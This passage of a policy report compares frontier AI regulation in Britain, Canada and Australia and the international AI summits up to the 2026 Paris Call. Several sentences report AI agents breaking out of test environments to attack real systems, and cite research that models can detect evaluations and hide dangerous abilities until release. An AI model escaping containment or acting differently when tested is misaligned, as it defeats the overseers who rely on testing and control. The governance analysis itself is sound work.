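| Controls on internal use, training and containment | What a developer must do before anyone outside uses the model |
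| Safety evidence before release | What a developer must show, and to whom |
| Incident reporting | Which failures count, and how soon a company must report them |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Who can stop a model, and on what grounds |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | What extra checks apply to models that anyone can download and keep |
| Liability and redress | Who compensates the people a model harms |
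| Protection for whistleblowers | How employees can report dangers without losing their jobs |

Kyle's plan to put the testing code into law would have dealt with the second gap and perhaps parts of the third and fifth. So by late 2026, Parliament's committees were asking for a far larger law than the one ministers had failed to introduce. The task had not become simpler, as it should have if the government was using the delay to narrow down what a law required.

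The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think a statute would be enough, so it recommended combining targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Seven of its eleven members were Labour MPs, so the demand for legislation did not come only from the opposition.

Even OpenAI, one of the companies a frontier law would bind, was by then asking governments for binding rules. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm. That could happen without a statute, but companies had recently shown that such a norm could be fragile.

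### AISI's dependence on goodwill

AISI tests a model before release only if the developer agrees to provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this voluntary testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers get free help from skilled testers, and British officials learn about a model's dangers before the public can use it.

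In September 2026 the arrangement temporarily broke down. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The next day Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic was declining to submit a model for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days, but that the institute can no longer take it for granted. They want AISI to put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as research on verification and support for British companies that test AI.

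AISI therefore depends partly on the goodwill of the US government. This weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because a British minister can do little to gain the cooperation of a developer that Washington has asked to wait. It also limits what a British law could achieve, since an Act of Parliament cannot bind the White House.

Suppose Parliament required developers to give AISI each frontier model for testing before selling it in Britain. If the White House then asked a developer to hold a model back from AISI, the developer would have to defy Washington, postpone its British launch or give up the British market. Postponing would usually be easiest. If the American review took 17 days longer than AISI wanted, British customers would wait about 17 days longer, plus the time AISI needed for its own tests.

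According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials have a different worry, that a new regulator could lead American companies to end AISI's early access. The worry is reasonable. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may share unfinished models, explain how its safeguards work and let its engineers talk freely to the testers, but it may send its lawyers and provide the minimum if the law requires it to cooperate. Companies would have even more reason to say little if AISI's findings could lead to a fine or a ban.

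But the fear applies most to a body that both advises companies and punishes them. Parliament could keep AISI as a technical institute and give enforcement to another body, or give AISI a right of access that it used only when a company refused. This reserve power might make voluntary cooperation more reliable, since a developer would gain nothing by refusing. Ministers have not publicly explained why neither design would work.

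### Reynolds's argument and Byrne's reply

Burnham changed his tone at the end of November. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably involved AI tools, he warned that AI could outpace human control, as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. He proposed four principles, which Khan lists as human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Burnham did not say whether any of them would become law.

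In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds, the business secretary, came close to ruling out a legal duty to test models independently before release. Reynolds argued that the duty would be counterproductive because Britain might take "a legal step" and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law by itself, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

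Byrne's point is hard to dispute as a matter of law. Parliament already sets security requirements for internet-connected devices, most of which are made abroad, without waiting for the manufacturers' home governments to act. *Guardrails for growth* concedes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. That makes it difficult to inspect a laboratory in California or punish a company with no assets in Britain, but Parliament can still make testing a condition of sale.

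There is some evidence on whether developers would find the condition commercially acceptable. Smith, who opposes new powers over AI companies, cites research by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, that compared release dates in Britain and the European Union with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has a comprehensive AI statute and Britain does not, so the four-percentage-point difference gives a rough idea of how many more releases developers might delay or withhold under a statute. This estimate could be too high, because the EU's strict competition and data rules also delay products. But a delay matters more if the model is the best one available for defending against hackers.

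The cost also depends on what the law contains. Large developers already run safety tests and have often given AISI their models voluntarily, so requiring them to do so would add little expense. A power to halt deployment or a broad liability for harm would worry them much more. A developer willing to accept a few weeks of testing to stay in a market of nearly 70 million people might hesitate if a British official could withdraw its product at short notice. Reynolds's warning is therefore more persuasive against a law that fills all ten gaps than against the bill Kyle had promised.

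Britain can also lose access without legislating. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, British users lost both models along with everyone else. A British law might give Washington a further reason for such controls, since Trump's officials have often criticised foreign rules on American technology companies. But if that is the concern, the argument is about diplomacy with one government. Reynolds's claim about what any single country can do is too broad, since South Korea, with a smaller economy than Britain's, has an AI statute in force.

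Seven weeks earlier, on 19 October, the government had tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that was in tension with Reynolds's position. It would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith explains that it could apply to foreign developers by treating them as critical suppliers if an energy company or data centre used their models. Smith objected mainly to the procedure, because ministers had added a very wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving MPs and peers perhaps a single day to examine it.

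The government presented the clause as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The clause could become the strictest British rule on frontier AI, or it could go unused, like the power in the Crime and Policing Act. Ministers would not have proposed it if they believed that any legal power over developers would make Britain lose its access. They seem to accept such powers for protecting infrastructure but resist them as a general condition of release.

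### What explains the missing bill

Labour's manifesto promised the deepfake ban in the same sentence as its promise on frontier models, and the party had the same majority and crowded timetable for both. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without consent, and Narayan listed the ban among the government's achievements. The ban applied mainly to individuals in Britain, and the victims of deepfakes were easy to identify, whereas the promise on frontier models applied to a few foreign companies whose cooperation the government wanted.

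This makes veto players in Parliament an unlikely explanation. By convention, the House of Lords does not block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, so Labour's frontier bill would have had unusual protection. Opposition inside the government is more plausible, since any minister responsible for growth could object before a draft reached Parliament. Ministers themselves also chose to add copyright to the bill, which gave it more opponents.

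Turnover explains some of the later delay. Changes of minister in 2025 and of prime minister in 2026 left the promise with fewer defenders, and the end of DSIT dispersed the people who might have revived it. But turnover does not explain the first long postponement, in February 2025, when Starmer and Kyle were both still in their posts. A change of governing party does not explain the delay either, because the only one, from Conservative to Labour in July 2024, produced the promise.

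Sunak's caution fits the learning explanation fairly well. His government said it did not understand the risks well enough to legislate, and it paid for an institute to study them. A minister later made a related argument to a parliamentary committee, suggesting that "static forms of regulation" might not be best adapted to AI. That is a good reason to avoid writing a particular test into an Act, but a weaker reason to have no Act, because Parliament can let ministers update the details by regulation, as the cyber clause would.

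If the government had been waiting for evidence, it should also have become more willing to legislate as the evidence grew worse. In 2026 AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems, and AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test within five hours. The evidence had some effect, since ministers responded with the cyber clause and a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. But they moved away from the manifesto promise. Sunak had wanted to wait until the risks were clearer. By December 2026 Burnham was describing the risks as urgent, while Reynolds gave a different reason to wait.

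Voluntary access has probably taken the place of a law to some extent. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the government threatens a law and the company offers something to avoid it. In Britain, the companies increasingly have the leverage, because they provide early access that the government values highly and officials hesitate to legislate in case they withdraw it. The more useful AISI becomes, the more the government has to lose by regulating the firms it depends on. When access failed in September, ministers had a strong argument for a statutory right to test, but they tabled a power limited to cybersecurity and left the general question to diplomacy.

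Dependence on foreign companies and on the American government is therefore the best explanation for what has happened since early 2025. It accounts for the first postponement, the officials' fears about AISI, the reason Reynolds gave, and the ease with which the same ministers could ban deepfakes. It cannot explain the vague wording of the King's Speech, which came six months before Trump returned to office and may reflect a new government that had not decided what it wanted. Kyle's promise looks sincere but time-inconsistent, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because Trump's election gave the government more to lose by keeping it.

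Burnham now wants to pursue AI safety through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Breese reports that he promised to put AI "centre stage" and to develop a "new global code". A government that fears acting first can be expected to support an international rule that it will not adopt alone. Doing so also earns it credit now and postpones the difficult choices. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China, so either could stop it. If ministers were serious about following an agreement with a law, they could draft the testing bill in the meantime and have its duties begin once the other governments had signed, but they have announced no such bill.

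## Canada and Australia: proposals that ended while the same party governed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order after voters replaced the governing party, but Canada's and Australia's proposals lapsed under the parties that made them. By late 2024 Canada's Liberals had an AI bill in Parliament, and Australia's Labor government had published a plan for compulsory rules. Both parties won re-election in spring 2025, yet neither went ahead with its proposal. Canada also changed prime minister without changing party, as Britain did in 2026.

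### Canada's AI bill and the code that was to precede it

Canada got further than Britain because its government put a text before Parliament. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the last of three Acts in Bill C-27, a bill mostly about privacy that ministers introduced on 16 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). A minister could have ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The Act covered only the private sector and left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

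After ChatGPT's release, the government wanted something in place sooner. On 27 September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. Signatories agreed to assess risks, test for bias, publish information about their systems, monitor them and secure them against attack. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code "a critical bridge" until AIDA came into force, much as the White House had described its company pledges two weeks earlier. AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct*, an unofficial record, lists 51 signatories by March 2025. They included IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere, but also a bank, a payments company and two research institutes.

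Champagne then proposed to rewrite much of the bill. In a letter to the House of Commons industry committee in November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) listed seven classes of high-impact use, such as hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems. Before putting such a system on the market for the first time, a developer would have had to:

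- assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause;
- take measures against those risks and test whether the measures worked;
- build in features that let people oversee the system;
- write a plain-language description of what the system could do and how it could fail;
- have a qualified outsider check that it had done all this.

The outside auditor would have reviewed the developer's work, a weaker check than testing the model independently. But a later change that altered the system's risks would have legally made it a new system, requiring the developer to repeat the process. The duties would not have applied during research and development, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without triggering them.

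Champagne wrote that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now" because expectations would be hard to change once AI had spread through society. This is the part of Collingridge's dilemma that favours acting early. He also argued that failing to legislate would make Canada less attractive to investors, because they would not know what rules to expect, but within two years the same party was making nearly the opposite economic argument.

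### Thirty-four committee meetings

The Liberals did not have a majority, but the bill passed its second reading on 24 April 2023 by more than 90 votes. It then went to the industry committee, where the government could be outvoted. Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of the bill, lists 34 committee meetings on it, the first five months after the vote and the last on 26 September 2024.

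According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), the committee heard from 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs. Many objected that the duties were vague and that officials had drafted the Act behind closed doors with selected companies. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the Act redesigned around workers' rights, human rights and privacy. The Assembly of First Nations said the government's failure to consult First Nations would probably lead to a lawsuit. Lawyers had similar complaints about the process. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* notes that AIDA's inclusion in a privacy bill surprised many people and that there had been no significant consultation beforehand.

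Others worried that the department responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it. Champagne's amendments would have given a new AI and Data Commissioner powers to investigate companies, enter their premises and test their systems. But the commissioner would still have worked inside the industry department, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a problem. Attard-Frost considered the amendments insufficient and too late.

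The bill's structure made the delay worse. Canadian committees normally go through a bill clause by clause, and AIDA was clause 39 of 40, after an entire privacy code. The committee was still arguing over the privacy clauses when it stopped work on the bill. British ministers later took a similar risk by combining frontier testing with copyright.

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau, who was resigning as Liberal leader, had Parliament prorogued until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session without an election. *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament*, a note by the law firm Blakes, listed bills on cybersecurity, privacy and AI among those that died as a result. MPs never had the chance to revive C-27, because Mark Carney, who won the Liberal leadership in March, called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return.

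AIDA died when Trudeau prorogued Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI. But by then the bill had been in committee for more than 20 months, and the committee had not discussed it for the last three. A shorter bill, or one that ministers had consulted on first, might have become law before the session ended. Attard-Frost blames weak drafting and limited consultation, as well as a government that was falling apart.

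### What the Liberals brought back

Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win the election and take a lighter approach to AI, but the Liberals won and took a lighter approach themselves. In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon the country's first minister for AI. In a speech the next month, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits. He also thought it would be hard for Canada to restrain AI while the United States and China did not want to. Champagne was still in the cabinet, as finance minister.

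The government's AI strategy of 4 June 2026 confirmed the change. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens* that the strategy's first pillar was "protecting Canadians", but that it proposed no new rules on how companies should use AI. Instead, the strategy repeated promises of new privacy and online safety laws, and critics said it lacked effective means of enforcement.

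The online safety bill followed six days later and the privacy bill soon after. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, counts both among a series of digital measures from the last two weeks before the summer break. These bills help to show how much the calendar mattered, because prorogation had ended four digital proposals at once:

| Proposal that died in January 2025 | What the Liberals did next |
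|---|---|
| Cybersecurity bill | Reintroduced it in June 2025 |
| Online harms bill | Introduced a revised version, Bill C-34, in June 2026 |
| Consumer privacy law (in C-27) | Introduced a new privacy bill in June 2026 |
| AIDA (in C-27) | Introduced no direct successor |

The privacy proposal had already lapsed once, when Parliament was dissolved in 2021, and the government still returned to it. Global News' *Liberals to introduce privacy reform bill expected to address AI, data* suggests that the new version would touch on AI too, but protecting personal data is a much narrower aim than making AI systems safe. Ministers could have reintroduced AIDA with the amendments Champagne had already drafted, but they chose not to, which suggests that lost time was not the only problem.

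### What Bill C-34 covers and what it leaves out

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, came from the culture minister, Marc Miller, rather than from Solomon. The Government of Canada (2026) justified it by saying that existing laws respond to harm after it happens and do very little to make online services prevent it. Most of the attention has gone to the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it also places a "duty to act responsibly" on companies that run AI chatbots.

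Under this duty, a company would have to reduce the risk of its chatbot producing seven kinds of harmful content, such as material that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm. It would also have to reduce the risk of the chatbot posing as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulating users into emotional attachment. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would also advise companies on when to alert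 the police.

| | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | High-impact uses of AI, and general-purpose systems | Large social media services and chatbots |
| Main risks | Physical, psychological and economic harm; biased output | Seven kinds of harmful content; listed chatbot behaviours |
| Duties before release | Risk assessment, tests of safeguards, outside audit | No specific duty to test a model |
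| Continuing duties | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Crisis intervention and a published safety plan |
| Enforcer | Commissioner inside the industry department | Independent commission |

C-34 is stronger than AIDA in some ways. Its regulator would be independent and could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Courts could impose larger fines for the most serious offences. The crisis duty is also more specific than anything in AIDA.

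C-34 regulates services rather than models. Suppose a developer sells one model both as a public chatbot and as a component that other companies build into their software. AIDA would have required the developer to assess the model before its first release, however customers used it. C-34 would apply to the chatbot but probably not to the component. Its seven kinds of harmful content do not include help with hacking or a model escaping its developer's control. Ministers could add to the list of harmful chatbot behaviours by regulation, but the bill would still not cover a model that no member of the public talks to.

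Canada therefore has no binding rules aimed at frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers jurisdictions without a frontier developer, found none outside the European Union that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Canada has the voluntary code and an AI safety institute, which the Trudeau government set up in November 2024 to do research and which has no powers over companies. Asked about AI safety in September 2026, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). Two months later, Canada signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety.

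Even the chatbot duties will take some time to become law. The House of Commons debated C-34 in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have gained a majority since the election, so the bill should pass the Commons if they want it to. It must then pass the Senate.

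After that, the cabinet decides when each part takes effect, and regulations must settle basic questions such as how large a service must be before the law applies. Geist complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later rules. Geist also quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimate, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules and issuing guidance. DLA Piper thinks it could take years for every provision to come into force. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, told The Canadian Press that the bill was an important first step, but that its effectiveness depended on how the details were worked out (*Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026).

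### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia never got as far as a bill. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, published a proposals paper on compulsory rules for AI in high-risk settings, along with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that companies could follow straight away. The paper argued that existing regulation was not fit for purpose when it came to the distinct risks of AI. It proposed ten "guardrails", which would require organisations to:

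1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality of their data;
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure people can oversee and intervene;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI;
7. let people affected by a system challenge its results;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
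9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo an assessment to certify that they comply.

The first nine items of the voluntary standard were nearly the same as those of the compulsory version. The tenth was consultation with the people affected by an organisation's systems, whereas the compulsory version required certification. A company that followed the standard would already have done most of what the law would have required. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the proposal would have added obligation and delegation but left precision about the same.

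The paper applied "high-risk" both to uses that could seriously affect people's rights, health or safety and to the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee all their uses. The guardrails would therefore have applied to frontier models, all of which came from abroad. The paper left open whether the government would amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or create a single AI Act. In November a Senate committee with a Labor chair recommended dedicated legislation covering the whole economy, but ministers had not chosen an option by the election of 3 May 2025.

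Labor won that election easily, but Husic lost his ministerial post soon afterwards. Labor's factions share out these posts, and his faction had to give one up. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report that ministers pause work on the guardrails until they had finished reviewing whether existing laws had gaps. It wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because it thought most harms from AI were versions of familiar harms that consumer, privacy and safety laws already covered. The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and warned that poorly designed regulation could hold this back. The figure did not measure how much the ten guardrails would reduce that gain.

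Two months later the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance that condensed the ten guardrails into six practices. In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, it dropped the idea of separate compulsory guardrails. It justified this by saying that Australia's existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, gave it a strong foundation, and that regulators could deal with AI in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.9 million, would test advanced systems, watch for new risks and advise on where the law fell short.

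In about 15 months, the same government had gone from calling existing regulation unfit to relying on it. The plan left room to change the law if gaps appeared, which is consistent with learning before legislating. But the commission had advised a pause until the reviews were finished, and ministers abandoned the guardrails without waiting for that. Husic, by then on the back benches, had argued for a single AI Act, saying that amending one law after another would leave the government chasing each new problem. Critics of the plan also pointed out that existing laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, the weakness Canadian ministers cited when they introduced C-34.

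### The calendar, the minister or the cost

The electoral calendar explains little of why Australia's proposal did not become law. Labor had only eight months before the election to turn a discussion paper into a bill, but it then won a new three-year term, and legislation became easier to pass. From July 2025 Labor and the Greens, who favoured AI regulation, together held 39 of the 76 Senate seats, enough to pass a bill without other votes. Labor had also shown that it could legislate quickly. In November 2024 it introduced a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and got it through both houses in about a week.

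New ministers had more influence, though it is hard to separate from the views of the leaders who appointed them. Solomon announced a different approach within a month of taking office, before any new evidence on AI risk could have persuaded the government, which fits the turnover explanation. But Carney created the post and appointed Solomon to it while promising to strengthen an economy under pressure from American tariffs, so the appointment may have been as much a result of the government's new priorities as a cause of them.

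Husic's removal is better evidence, because it resulted from factional bargaining, not a dispute over AI. The guardrails lost their main defender in the cabinet, and the government dropped the policy seven months later. But Husic had not secured a decision on a bill while he was minister. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had commissioned the Productivity Commission's inquiry in December 2024, when Husic still held the post, so the economic case against the guardrails was likely to reach the cabinet whoever was minister. Husic might have delayed the decision or won a narrower law, but he probably could not have decided the outcome alone.

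The changed view of costs best explains what both governments did after their elections. In 2023 Champagne had treated clear rules as a way to attract investment. By 2025 Solomon and the Productivity Commission were treating new rules as a possible drag on growth. Neither country had tried such rules in between, so both had learned little about what they would cost, but their circumstances had changed. Trump was back in office and opposed to AI regulation, productivity was weak in both countries, and ministers were competing for data centres and AI investment. These circumstances and Solomon's remark about the United States and China support the competition explanation.

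Fear of offending Washington or American companies cannot fully explain why the proposals ended, however. Australia's social media ban and Canada's C-34 both apply to large American firms and carry heavy penalties. Both governments were willing to regulate these companies when the victims were children and voters could easily picture the harm. Britain's Labour government similarly banned sexual deepfakes but not untested models. A law on general-purpose models would protect people from accidents that have mostly not happened yet, and its costs would fall on an industry that ministers were trying to attract.

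Little evidence suggests that the voluntary instruments replaced a law in the way Segerson and Miceli describe. Few frontier developers are known to have signed Canada's code, and Australia did not ask companies to sign its standard. Neither government defended its change of course by citing how well companies were following the voluntary instruments.

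## The AI summits: what governments signed from Bletchley to the Paris Call

Governments that hesitate to regulate AI alone have repeatedly promised to cooperate on it. Since November 2023 they have held four AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. In November 2026 France also gathered a smaller group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. None of the resulting texts is a treaty, and none created a body to check whether the signatories complied.

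| Text | Who signed | Notable absentees | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | To cooperate on frontier risks | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | To cooperate further | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, and others later | DeepSeek | To publish safety frameworks | The next summit |
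| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Few | To share the benefits of AI | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | United States, China, Google, Meta | Common evaluation and incident alerts | None |

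### Four summits

The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration, a text on frontier AI that both the United States and China agreed to, as a "world-first agreement". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangers, but no government promised to make them do so.

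The summit had more effect through what Britain organised around it. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister listed a new scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute, and work to persuade companies to publish their safety policies. Four developers also agreed to let the institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British technology department about mandatory rules, it said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

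Fewer governments signed the leaders' text at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the United States, nine of its close partners and the European Union. The results featured in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include the leaders' agreement to launch an international network of AI safety institutes.

France called its meeting an "AI Action Summit" and devoted much of it to investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations presented work on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, backed the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Knott noted in *Paris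 AI Summit summary* that the statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025) reported that Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation, while Britain thought the statement did not go far enough on national security. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, quote a simpler British explanation, that the country would sign only what was "in the UK's national interest". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain may have refused in order to defend Bletchley's focus on safety. That is a generous reading, since British ministers were delaying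 their own AI bill that same month, partly to align with Trump.

India's AI Impact Summit moved further from safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported infrastructure investment pledges of more than $250 billion. The declaration set out voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). It committed its signatories to almost nothing on safety, though it had more of them than any earlier summit declaration. The United States and Britain both signed this time. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 signatories at the close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later figure of 91 countries and organisations.

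### The Seoul promise of safety frameworks

The companies' text at Seoul was more demanding than the governments'. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, and Britain added more companies by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to cover four steps:

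1. Define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
2. Assess whether a model has reached a threshold or is close to one.
3. Apply safeguards that keep the risk below it.
4. If no safeguard can do that, do not develop or deploy the model.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and show that they work. If users can easily get around the filters, the company has promised to hold the model back.

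The companies chose their own thresholds and tests and judged their own results, so two companies could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. They were supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

The deadline still had an effect. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon published its own on the opening day. By March 2025 the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with such policies, ten of them from the original sixteen. IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu were among the original signatories missing from the count. xAI had produced only a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It planned to revise the draft within three months but took about six. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before companies were asked for them at Seoul, so the summit mainly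 spread an existing practice to companies slower to adopt it.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, which means much of the shortfall came from omitting things that a competitor already did. The scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved. Industries such as nuclear power also had decades to develop the standards SaferAI used.

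A threshold also depends on a reliable test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Such a model might pass a test and show the dangerous ability only after release. Rost nevertheless treats companies' voluntary commitments as the "actually operative" form of governance for the most capable systems, which makes the weaknesses of those commitments more serious.

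Some companies have since weakened the fourth step, the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Both companies kept a framework, so they still met the part of the Seoul promise that outsiders can easily check.

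No court, regulator or other body had authority to decide whether a company had broken the promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was meeting its public commitments, and the dispute went no further.

At Seoul, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also described an "ambition" for governments to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers, for discussion before the French summit. But the Paris statement contained no shared thresholds. The companies' promise specified who had to publish what, so journalists could list the companies that missed the deadline. Twenty-seven countries and the EU shared the governments' ambition, so no single minister could be blamed when it was not achieved.

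### What the Paris Call added

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, after a year in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real companies. The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations on the first day. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

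The Paris Call returned to AI safety, which the New Delhi summit had largely dropped. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers safe reporting channels and protection from retaliation, which in many countries would require a change in the law.

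The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already refuses outside testers could sign that without changing anything. Signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Britain and Canada have no binding standards for frontier models, so the clause has little to apply to there until they legislate. The published copies also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits it.

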